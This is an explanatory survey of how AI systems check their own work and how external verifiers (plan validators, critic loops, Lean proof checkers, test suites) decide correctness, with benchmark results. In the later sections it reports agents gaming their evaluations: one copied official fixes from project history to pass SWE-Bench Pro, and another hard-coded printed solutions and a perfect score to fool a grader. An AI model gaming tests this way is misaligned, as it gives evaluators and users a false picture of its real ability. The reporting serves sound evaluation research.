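### Training agents to check and repair

Several teams have trained models to get better at checking their own work. All of the teams relied on an outside signal of correctness during training, such as tests, reference answers or another model's judgments.

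Luo and colleagues trained a weaker model, the student, to check its own work by having a stronger model, GLM-5.2, demonstrate. The student works on a task until it has a complete solution. GLM-5.2 then takes over with instructions to test the solution, repair any faults and test it again. The researchers keep the run only if the final result passes the task's official tests. They then train the student on GLM-5.2's part of the run, with the student's part supplied as context.

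They compared this with the usual method, in which the student learns from complete runs by the stronger model. Both methods used the same tasks, about 7,500 for each student.

| Student | TerminalBench 2.1 before training | Change after copying complete runs | Change after learning from its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | +1.1 points | +9.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | +8.6 points | +16.9 points |
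| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | +7.1 points | +11.6 points |

Copying complete runs teaches a student to check GLM-5.2's solutions, whose mistakes may differ from the student's own. This copying also lowered the three students' scores by 6 to 26 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs that was not part of the training. With the new method, one student lost 2 points on that benchmark and the other two gained 2 and 4.

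On average, the new method raised the accuracy of the students' first solutions by 5.5 points and added 7.2 points to the improvement they made once they had a solution to check. Luo and colleagues don't separate detection from repair in these results. Repair is the more likely source of the later gain, since GLM-5.2 exposed only 54% of its own errors but fixed 76% of the ones it exposed.

These students' total token use fell by 0.3% to 22% on tasks that every version could solve, even though more checking usually takes more tokens, as it does at higher effort settings. They wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text but took fewer turns, so they reread the history less often.

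### Handing part of the check to a program

Very small models make mistakes even when checking simple arithmetic. A model with a billion parameters may accept that 237 + 321 = 556, for example. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) had such models write a short program to repeat the calculations in each proposed solution. A code interpreter runs the program, and the method discards solutions that fail this check. The model then scores the remaining solutions, and the scores decide the final answer.

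With 64 solutions to choose from, this filter raised a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by 5.2 points on competition mathematics and 2.7 points on school arithmetic. In a related test on competition mathematics, the model outscored a Llama model eight times its size, though the larger model gave only one answer per question.

The method improves error detection but not repair, because it only removes solutions. Any correct solution it rejects is lost. It helped most on problems of medium difficulty. Scores fell slightly on the hardest problems and in geometry, presumably because errors there were more often in the reasoning than in the arithmetic.

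The same idea can work for facts. When the model compared its claims with Wikipedia articles, its score on history questions rose from 27.3% to 32.7%. With documents GPT-4o wrote for the purpose, the score reached 38.7%, so the gain depends heavily on the quality of the evidence.

The models get an outside signal from the interpreter each time they check an answer. They also needed an outside signal in training, where they learned from example checks written by GPT-4o-mini. Without that training, they judged solutions poorly.

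### Training models to find flaws in their own reasoning

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* tested whether a model becomes better at checking as it becomes better at solving, using three small Qwen2.5 models. Some versions learned to solve mathematics problems, and others learned only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. The table shows how well each version then judged solutions written by another model.

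| Model size | Before training | After learning to solve | After learning to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the two smaller models to solve problems did little to improve their checking, but for the largest model it worked almost as well as training it to judge answers. The advantage of training models separately to judge answers may therefore shrink as models get larger.

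Models that learned to judge also solved problems about as well as models trained directly to solve them, and their answers were shorter. When the researchers gave the largest model a partly finished solution with inserted mistakes, the version that had learned to judge recovered more often. The outside signal was a reference answer for each problem, which limits the method to questions with known answers.

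Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose have no final number to compare with a reference answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They aimed to make the model as strict as the verifier in grading its proofs.

Mathematicians first scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and a verifier model learned to predict these scores. But the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while reporting flaws that didn't exist. Mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's criticism, and a second model learned from these grades to tell whether the reported flaws were real.

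The proof-writing model then had to add an assessment of each proof it wrote. Its reward, provided that the answer had the right format, was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its criticism.

A model receives a reward of 0 if it writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect, 0.24 if it correctly identifies the flaws and scores the proof zero, and 1 if it writes a perfect proof and recognises it as perfect. Its best strategy is therefore to find and fix flaws before answering.

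This training aims to teach the model both to find errors and to fix them. When the model could revise its proofs up to seven times, their average score rose substantially, although the scores came from the team's own verifier. Using a large search in which it wrote and checked its own proofs, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Mathematicians' grading of these contest results was the outside signal, but in the last two rounds of training the team replaced new human labels with the combined verdicts of many automated checks.

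Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, built on this work at Nvidia but dropped the reward for self-assessment. They used two versions of the same model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, as judges. One was trained on examples of proofs, criticism and revisions, most of them checks of finished proofs. The other was trained by reinforcement learning to write better proofs. Each version judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts were favourable. Otherwise it used the criticism to revise the best proofs, for up to eight rounds.

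The team tested different panels on 300 difficult proofs. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of an acceptance, calculated from the two error rates.

| Judges | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 8 of 8 verdicts | 31.6% | 22.8% | 2.4 |
| Version trained to write proofs, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 2.9 |
| Version trained on proofs, criticism and revisions, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 6.9 |
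| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 17 |
| Both trained versions, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 2.4 |

Training the model to write proofs made it stricter when judging them, but its verdicts were hardly more informative. Training on examples of criticism helped more, and the two trained versions caught some of each other's errors. Requiring a unanimous verdict means rejecting four out of five correct proofs, but this is reasonable in a search because a rejected proof can still be revised, whereas wrongly accepting one ends the search for new proofs.

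The ratio of 17 is uncertain because it depends on a handful of wrong acceptances. The reference labels also came from a jury of three other language models, which can share the panel's mistakes. One proof received full marks in all 16 of the panel's verdicts and all eight of the original model's, but the jury scored it zero, and an explicit counterexample refutes its conclusion.

At the 2026 Olympiad, the system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The panel accepted proofs of four problems, and the official graders gave all four full marks. On the other two, both the panel and the jury rated the work too highly, by about two points in total. The run used 2.31 billion tokens for all six problems. The examples that taught checking and revision came from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which served as the outside signal.

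Proof checkers can supply a more reliable signal. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a language in which a program checks proofs, to help label each step of an ordinary written proof. Verifiers trained on these labels did better on four of five benchmarks than verifiers trained on a well-known set of human labels. They also chose better proofs from several candidates, so the gain was in detecting errors. Part of the gain may come from training on proofs instead of other kinds of solution. Lean was needed only to prepare the training data. The finished verifier is a language model that reads ordinary prose, so its approval does not carry Lean's guarantees.

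## How external verifiers decide correctness

Lean's guarantees come from a program that applies fixed rules to every step of a proof, and a plan validator does the same for plans. Either can serve as the verifier in a generate-and-test loop, which samples answers from a solver until the verifier accepts one:

```
feedback = none
repeat at most N times:
    answer = solver(task, feedback)
    accepted, feedback = verifier(task, answer)
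    if accepted: return answer
return "no answer found"
```

If the verifier is sound, every answer the loop returns meets the specification. The proof takes two lines:

1. The loop returns an answer only if the verifier has accepted it.
2. A sound verifier accepts an answer only if it meets the specification.

Neither line mentions the solver, so the guarantee holds even for a solver that writes plans at random.

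The loop of solving and verifying can still return nothing, or cost a lot before it returns an answer. If a solver's attempts are independent, cost 43 cents each and succeed once in 1,000 tries, a correct answer costs $430 on average. If the verifier also rejects half of the correct answers, the average cost of getting one accepted doubles to $860. When the loop returns nothing, the task may still have a solution.

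### The plan validator VAL

VAL takes a PDDL domain file, a task file and one or more plans. Before it simulates a plan, it checks that the files are well formed and that every action has arguments of the right type. The effects of each action are fixed, so a plan always produces the same sequence of states, and checking it requires no judgement.

VAL can also check plans in which actions take time and quantities change continuously. Howey and colleagues used it in planning operations for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery charged from sunlight while other activities drained it. The charge had to stay above a minimum throughout, so checking it only at the start and end of each activity could miss a drop in between. VAL calculates the charge as a function of time and checks for moments when it crosses the minimum.

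One of their examples shows what such a check involves. A plan must satisfy

(*t*² − 9*t* + 14 ≥ 0) or (*t* > 1 and *t* ≤ 8)

at every moment between *t* = 0 and *t* = 10. The first condition fails between 2 and 7, where the quadratic is negative, but the second holds there, so the plan passes. To establish this, the program has to find where the quadratic crosses zero. Some functions are too complicated for VAL to do so, and the user can then tell it to assume that the condition holds. The verdict is valid only if that assumption is true.

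When a precondition fails, VAL can use the precondition's logical form to suggest how to satisfy it. The tool's download page, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, gives the example of Bob, who can review a book only if he has it open in his possession or knows that it isn't worth reading. If he has a worthwhile book but it is closed, VAL's advice is to make "book open" true or "worth reading" false. VAL can also continue past a failed action and report later errors, which gives a solver more feedback than the first error alone.

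VAL comes with no warranty of reliability and has had bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich's formally verified validator gives stronger assurance, but it covers a smaller part of PDDL, without timed actions or continuous change. Its definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines, compared with 224 lines of program code in VAL. The length matters because a person still has to read the definition and decide whether it is the right one.

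### Many critics in one loop

Real plans often have to satisfy requirements that no single program checks. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes LLM-Modulo, a version of the generate-and-test loop for such cases. A language model proposes a plan and a bank of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible or whether the plan stays within budget. They can be validators like VAL, simulators or ordinary test programs. Soft critics, which may be language models, judge things like style and fit with the user's preferences.

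Each critic may need the plan in a different format, so a language model translates it. A controller then combines the criticisms into one prompt for the next attempt. It can also vary the prompts so the solver doesn't keep proposing similar plans. The system returns a plan only when all the hard critics approve it. Adding an unreliable critic with a veto can't let a wrong plan through, although it may block correct ones. The translation is a weaker point because the critics approve the translated plan, so the guarantee applies to the user's plan only if the user receives that version or the translation is exact.

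In this framework, experts help write the model of a domain once, and users help clarify each task. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of the loop itself, because someone who prompts a language model until its plan looks right may be supplying the solution without noticing. The questioners of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, gave away the answers in the same way.

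*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the framework on four kinds of scheduling problem, with at most ten rounds per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with a single answer and with the loop.

| Model | Travel planning | Trip planning | Meeting planning | Calendar scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 → 15.0 | 6.2 → 12.1 | 32.8 → 51.9 | 36.9 → 61.6 |
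| GPT-4o | 8.3 → 23.9 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 56.1 → 83.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 → 25.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 | 57.1 → 69.5 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

Trip planning means finding a route through several cities. One critic checks the number of days in each city, another checks that the flights exist, and a third checks that the traveller is in the right place for each event. The loop helped least on the 200 hardest tasks, which had ten cities each. GPT-4o solved none of them without the loop and six with it, while GPT-4o-mini solved none either way.

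The guarantee covers only what the critics check. In meeting planning, the goal is to see as many friends as possible. But the critic that Gundawar and colleagues describe checks only whether each meeting can take place, so it would accept a schedule with fewer meetings than possible.

The study doesn't show how much the content of the criticism mattered. Gundawar and colleagues ran the models at a setting that makes their output nearly identical each time, so repeating the original prompt would have produced few new answers. They did not compare the loop with sampling varied answers, which had worked about as well as criticism for GPT-4 in most of Stechly and colleagues' tests.

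### What the loop did for o1

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* tested OpenAI's o1 models in the same kind of loop on five difficult sets of tasks. Each set ran for about ten rounds at most, and stopped earlier if progress levelled off or the cost grew too high. The arrows run from the result with a single answer to the result with the loop, and the costs are for the whole set.

| Tasks | o1-preview: solved | Rounds | Cost | o1-mini: solved | Rounds | Cost |
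|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20–40 steps (110) | 23.6% → 98.2% | 7 | $52 → $139 | 0.9% → 10% | 4 | $16 → $41 |
| Sokoban (55) | 12.7% → 43.6% | 7 | $43 → $203 | 10.9% → 12.7% | 4 | $5 → $17 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points (50) | 64% → 94% | 10 | $27 → $56 | 50% → 84% | 15 | $3 → $14 |
| Travel planning (180) | 10% → 65% | 10 | $68 → $432 | 1.7% → 41.1% | 10 | $12 → $97 |
| Trip planning, 10 cities (200) | 4% → 15.5% | 4 | $131 → $535 | 1% → 3.5% | 4 | $20 → $78 |

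Retries alone can't explain the Blocksworld result. Seven independent attempts, each with a 23.6% chance of success, would solve about 85% of the tasks if all were equally hard, and fewer if they weren't. o1-preview solved 98.2%, so VAL's feedback probably helped it repair its plans. In Sokoban the same calculation gives about 61%, but the loop solved only 43.6%, which suggests that the model had almost no chance of solving some of the puzzles. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see how it used the feedback.

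For o1-preview, using the verifier loop instead of a single answer changed the cost per solved task much less than the success rate. The cost fell from $2.00 to $1.29 in Blocksworld and rose from $6.13 to $8.47 in Sokoban. The single-answer figures also leave out the cost of finding out which answers are right, whereas the loop checks answers as it runs. Trip planning was expensive with either method. The researchers stopped the loop after four rounds and $535, with 31 of the 200 trips solved, or about $17 each.

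Running a cheap model in a loop with a verifier can cost less and solve more problems than using an expensive model once. On calendar scheduling, o1-mini answered the whole test set for $2.70 and got 94% right. GPT-4o-mini, running for 50 rounds with a verifier, cost $2.48 and got 97%. The loop returned no answer for the remaining 3%, whereas o1-mini gave wrong answers for its 6%, with nothing to mark them as wrong. The loop worked because GPT-4o-mini already had a fair chance of solving these tasks. On ten-city trips it had almost no chance, and ten rounds did not improve its results.

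Training a model on plans that a verifier has accepted can also reduce the number of tokens it needs to solve a task. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, had the small model Qwen3-14B reason through Blocksworld tasks in which the situation changes partway. The verifier, VAL, accepted plans for 24 of them. After training on those 24 plans, the model solved 57 of 80 new tasks without reasoning first, up from one before training. With reasoning but no training, it had solved 30, using about 86 times as many tokens as the trained version. Eight repetitions of the training all produced large gains. However, training on plans selected with VAL was not reliably better than training on plans the model selected itself. In the first comparison, the model solved 102 of 160 tasks with VAL's selection and 69 with its own, but the advantage was inconsistent over eight further runs and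 could have been due to chance.

### Why not run a planner instead?

VAL needs the same formal model as a classical planner, so anyone who can run the validator can run a planner too. For Blocksworld, this is a decisive objection to pairing a reasoning model with VAL. In the o1 study, solving 98.2% of the larger tasks cost $139, while the researchers report that Fast Downward solved their whole planning dataset almost for free. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that where a planner can solve the problem, it may be orders of magnitude more efficient.

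Planners can't solve every task written in PDDL. On Corrêa and colleagues' competition tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than all three planners in four of the eight domains. VAL checked its plans, so they were as trustworthy as the planners' own. A user with the PDDL files could run the planners first and pay for a model only where they fail. Based on the best result in each domain, the planners and Gemini together would have solved at least 282 of the 360 tasks, compared with at least 253 for the planners alone.

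The objection also overlooks that a verifier can often check plans that a planner can't search for. Howey and colleagues developed VAL's advice partly for this reason. In space operations, people drew up the plans because the tasks involved functions that planners couldn't handle or goals that no planning language could express. The essential physical constraints were still simple enough to model, so VAL could check whether the plans were executable.

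Checks are also easier to combine than search programs. Suppose a travel agency decides that no customer should change trains after midnight. A programmer can add one function that looks for such changes in a finished itinerary. A search program would need a way to represent the rule and a heuristic that still works once the rule applies. Language models can help write the checks. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write critics for their scheduling tasks. After small fixes, such as correcting a function call, these worked as well as the benchmark's own.

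A planner should be tried first whenever it can read the task and finish in time. The loop is for tasks that the planner fails to solve, or for which no search program exists.

### Proof checkers and the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has many problems, such as proving a famous conjecture, where a program can check a solution but could not be relied on to find one. Lean, which dates from 2013, is a program that checks proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as reducing the need for repeated manual checking. A mathematician or language model writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program, the kernel, checks each step against the rules of logic.

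On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. At 17 million lines, it was far too long for anyone to read. One day later, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

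The certification is based on four questions. According to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published them nine days earlier as a test for AI-written Lean proofs.

| Question | What could go wrong | What the communities did |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It might express something easier than the Riemann hypothesis | Used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
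| Does the code compile? | Parts might be missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | A theorem with the right name might have different content | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | A bug in Lean or malicious code might let a false proof through | Several independently written checkers examined an export that contained no running code |

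The answer to the first question was unusually secure because the hypothesis had been formally stated before there was a proof of it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced the statement. KIberblick points out that Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit the proof.

A Lean file can also compile without proving much, because its writer can declare an unproved claim as an axiom. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, therefore listed every axiom behind the main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones. A second, independently written kernel then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on and found no errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the same kernel on the full proof in under 28 minutes.

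Using several checkers protects against bugs in any one of them, such as those Abdulaziz and Lammich found in VAL. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. None of these checks depends on how reliable Claude is, so a model that often makes mistakes can still produce a proof that deserves full confidence, as the two-line argument about the generate-and-test loop implies.

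The check does not explain the proof. Rubinstein began writing a readable account of the proof with the help of several AI models. Within two days it was 265 pages long, but it still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that it did not prove.

### Checks during the reasoning

All the loops described so far check a finished answer. By then, a reasoning model may have written thousands of tokens based on an early mistake, and an agent may already have sent money to the wrong account. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the model's work while it is still reasoning.

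In a maze puzzle, for example, the system periodically gives a second copy of the model the reasoning so far and asks it to list the moves made. A program checks these moves while the original model keeps writing. If a move goes through a wall, the system discards everything written since the copy started, adds a note about the error and lets the model continue from there. After five unsuccessful corrections, it returns "No solution". With agents, the system holds back any action that would change a record until the checks have finished.

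Bhat and colleagues tested a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, comparing checks during the reasoning with checks of only the final answer, using the same verifiers and up to four attempts. Checking during the reasoning raised accuracy from 88.8% to 97.9% on mazes, from 74.8% to 85.3% on questions about maps, and from 64.0% to 76.5% on programming tasks.

They also give a simple mathematical model of why early correction helps. Suppose a sound chain of reasoning goes wrong with probability δ at each step, and a faulty one recovers with probability γ. In the long run it is sound a fraction γ/(γ + δ) of the time, by the same reasoning as for repeated revision. If a verifier catches a share β of the faults and its feedback repairs a caught fault with probability φ, the chance of recovery becomes

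βφ + (1 − β)γ.

If a sound chain of reasoning has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step (δ) and a faulty one has a 2% chance of recovering (γ), an unchecked chain is sound half the time in the long run. A verifier that catches 90% of faults, with feedback that repairs half of those, raises the chance of recovery to 45.2% per step, and the chain is then sound about 96% of the time. False alarms reduce this benefit. If the verifier also objects to 5% of sound steps, and half of those objections lead the model into error, the chain is sound about 91% of the time.

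The verifier receives only what a copy of the model extracts from the reasoning, so the guarantee depends on that extraction being correct. The extraction was wrong for 0.04% of maze positions and for none of about 14,600 agent actions. It would probably be harder with free-flowing arguments than with mazes.

To verify an agent's actions, someone must first turn a company's written rules into programs. Bhat and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 do this. One rule required refunds for cancelled orders to go back to the original means of payment, so the model wrote a function that compares the refund account with the original payment account before the refund goes through. In another version, the model wrote a formal specification of the rules in Lean, a verifier for each rule, and a proof that each verifier matches the specification. A person then has to review only the specification.

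On a test of telephone-company customer service, checks based on the written policy alone raised the Qwen3 model's score from 32.2% to 42.1%. Adding rules drawn from earlier runs raised it to 71.1%. One of these rules corrected the policy, which allowed a top-up of at most two gigabytes of data where the test required exactly two. The score reached 87.7% when a small language model also listed the actions that each request called for. More than four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from information outside the written policy, and some of it came from studying the benchmark. On a different test, where agents book travel, GPT-5.4, a stronger solver, gained less, going from 55.0% to 57.7%.

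### How much each kind of verifier guarantees

If a verifier isn't sound, the quality of the solver matters again. A loop returns only answers that the verifier has approved, so the odds that a returned answer is right are the solver's odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of an approval. Allowing more rounds raises the chance that the loop returns an answer without raising the chance that the answer is right. The last column of the table applies this formula to a solver that is right 5% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues measured the table's two finite ratios on school arithmetic.

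| Verifier | What an approval means | Likelihood ratio | Returned answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound checker | The answer meets the specification | Unlimited | 100% |
| Test suite | The answer passed the cases tested | Depends on the tests | Depends on the tests |
| Different, stronger model | Another model found no fault | 47.5 | 71% |
| Same model | The solver found no fault in its own answer | 1.6 | 8% |

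A sound checker gives a stronger guarantee than a test suite because it covers every case in the specification. A test suite gives definite results only for the cases it includes.

The order of verifiers below the sound checker is only a rule of thumb. When agents tested their own work on command-line tasks, a pass had a ratio of about 2.3, compared with 47.5 for the stronger model on arithmetic. A careless test suite could easily do worse than GPT-5, which labelled short Blocksworld plans almost perfectly.

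The choice of verifier matters most when the solver is weak. When the stronger model checks the 5% solver's answers, more than a quarter of those returned are still wrong, so such a solver is safe to use only with a sound checker.

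## What an external verifier leaves undecided

A sound verifier settles whether an answer meets its specification, but someone has to write that specification. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually safe case, because experts had vetted its formal statement before anyone had a proof. Few people who want a plan or a program have a specification that has been vetted as carefully.

### Mistranslated goals

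A user who doesn't know PDDL can ask a language model to write the goal. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models from 2025 on this task. Employees of their company wrote 90 goals for eight domains, including a shooting game and a strategy game. More than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL. Each model received the domain file, a list of objects and one goal. For 45 of the goals, the right response was to explain that the domain could not express them.

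All six models got more than 92% of the goals right, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 96%. The most common mistake was writing a PDDL goal for a request that the domain couldn't express, which each model did two to four times. Only one of the 540 responses contained invalid PDDL, so a syntax check would have caught almost none of the errors.

One tester's request was to eliminate two bots within ten seconds. The domain file covers weapons, ammunition and health but has no clock. Suppose a model drops the time limit and writes this:

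```
(:goal (and (eliminated b1) (eliminated b2)))
```

A planner might then have the player shoot the first bot, cross the map for ammunition and shoot the second bot four minutes later. VAL would correctly accept this plan because it reaches the goal in the file. The tester would notice the mistake only by reading the plan or watching the game.

The results depend on a carefully written prompt. The models wrote far more goals for inexpressible requests before Balyo and colleagues added a list of reasons why a goal might not be expressible. The models also had less to do than many users would ask of them, since experts had already written the domain file. Newer models may well do better, but part of a request can still get lost without anyone counting it as an error. In the test, "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" counts as expressible, but the models could write only a goal clause,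 which can state the amount but not the speed.

### The ceiling set by incomplete tests

Most programs have no complete formal specification, so people check them with tests that cover only some of the possible inputs. Suppose a solver is right 10% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 100 correct ones and 45 wrong ones pass, so about 69% of the accepted programs are correct.

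Drawing more samples raises the chance of finding a program that passes, from 14.5% with one sample to 79% with ten, but 31% of the programs the loop returns are wrong however many samples it draws. A model that gets 75% right on its first attempt is therefore more accurate than this loop at any budget.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this limit early, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, and measured it on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger hidden set to decide which programs were correct. Programs from weaker models more often passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Several weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. In one problem, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty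 solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers.

When tasks differ in difficulty, extra samples can lower the share of returned answers that are correct. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 1% chance, while the tests still pass 5% of wrong programs. With one attempt per task, 87% of the accepted programs are correct, because most of them come from easy tasks. With unlimited attempts, every task ends with an accepted program, and only 56% of those are correct.

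Stroebl and colleagues saw this effect in their data. They then scored each correct program 1 and each wrong one −4, so returning a program raises the expected score only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct. The best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in this comparison, even though the scoring included no penalty for extra attempts.

The models studied were from 2024 or earlier, and a subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. Current models also have a ceiling, but stronger solvers and better tests both raise it.

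Later measurements of how often programs that pass their tests are wrong vary widely. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 repaired programs that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, but differed from the reference solution. Four (1.85%) were wrong. The paper also cites another team's figure of 6.5% for a sample of 101 LiveCodeBench programs. These rates are probably close to the best case, because contest organisers design their tests to catch wrong solutions and a repair starts from a nearly correct program.

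Real software projects are much further from it. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports how project maintainers judged AI-written changes to their own software. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The Decoder notes that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike a human contributor, could not respond to feedback.

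All three figures are shares of the answers that passed, so they reflect the solver's accuracy as well as the quality of the tests. None of them can go into the formula as a false acceptance rate.

Adding tests helps catch wrong changes, but it can also cause correct ones to be rejected. *SWE-ABS* (2026) presents stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and examines 100 changes that passed the old tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 47 had wrong logic, and 35 handled the main case but missed others. However, for 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the reference fix, so they could reject a correct change written differently. Correct changes often differ from the reference. In a study cited in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 45 of 177 correct repairs differed from the developers' code.

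Wu and colleagues also separate the tests a solver could use while it worked from those held back until the end. An agent that revises its program until the visible tests pass has used those tests to select the program, so passing them is weaker evidence of correctness than passing tests that had no influence on the result.

### Passing by looking up the fix

Tests check only the finished program, so they can't distinguish a fix the model worked out from one it copied. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the set of software repairs from the effort study, gave agents a copy of each project that could still contain its later history, including the official fix.

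Sun and colleagues found that agents read the reference fix more often at higher effort settings. On the 44 tasks in their sample, GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at very high effort. In one task, with reasoning switched off, the agent repaired faulty code from the description alone, at a cost of $0.19. At very high effort, it did the same work, then searched the project's history, found the reference fix, and copied it over its own file. It checked that the two files matched exactly before submitting. This run cost $1.00, and both runs passed the tests.

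The researchers then removed the history and blocked access to most of the web. At very high effort, GPT-5.6-sol's solve rate fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models in the study dropped by 11 to 30 percentage points at their highest setting. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks at very high effort and 9.1% at low effort, but the restrictions stopped it.

For this model, the apparent benefit of extra effort disappeared in the corrected version. Its solve rate rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at higher effort in the original version, but was 59.1% at both settings in the corrected one. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash still gained 16 and 18 points from low to maximum effort, though. With 44 tasks, each of these figures is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

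GPT-5.6-sol probably didn't need most of the fixes it read. It looked at the official fix on 33 tasks, but only eight of the tasks it had solved became failures in the corrected version. Someone who just wants a bug repaired may not mind a copied fix, since the fix is correct. The copying matters to anyone who uses the score to predict how the model will handle a new bug with no published fix.

### Faults in the verifier itself

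A verifier is a program and can contain mistakes. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to restore scientific software that no longer ran and to build engineering and business programs from written specifications. Hidden programs graded the results. While building and auditing these graders, the researchers found 28 faults in them. Of these, 24 made the graders reject correct work and two made them accept wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model.

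Some of the faults were in the reference answers. Three models independently produced identical currency figures that disagreed with the reference, which included a scaling factor that the specification never defined. In other cases, the grader's accuracy limits were tighter than the method prescribed in the specification could meet. Liu and colleagues found four such limits when they solved every case with that method.

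The two faults that accepted wrong work are more worrying for a generate-and-test loop, because it stops at the first acceptance. One grader gave full marks for getting 90% of the cases right. A program needed only 12 of 13 circuit designs to be right, so it could pass even when the checker had proved one of its circuits wrong. The other graded programs that calculate how fluids flow. A real solver divides the space into a grid and works out the flow from cell to cell. One agent's 134-line program had no grid. It evaluated the exact solutions printed in the specification and reported a hard-coded perfect score on a test of whether fluid was appearing from nowhere. After the researchers renamed one output field, the program passed every check.

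The grader had accepted a number that it should have calculated from the program's output. The three strongest models had written real solvers for the same task, but their full marks were not evidence of this, and the researchers withdrew an earlier claim based on those marks.

The split of 24 to two probably understates how often verifiers accept wrong work, because a rejection gives someone a reason to look for the cause, while a wrong answer that passes looks like a success. Comparing several models' answers with the reference is an easy way to find cases to inspect, though models also share errors. In one case, four models agreed on an answer that differed from the reference, but the reference was right by its own definition. The program that generated the reference had repaired a self-crossing shape before measuring its area, and the grader had not.

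Widely used tests have such faults too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. A review assisted by AI agents identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a review by experienced engineers, with five assigned to each task, identified 249. Some tests required details missing from the task description. Others checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass, and the engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

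The best models' pass rate had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, and those passes are poor evidence of its ability. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. The 44 tasks sampled in the effort study come from the same collection, so faulty tests may have caused some of the failures there.

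### Tasks without a formal standard

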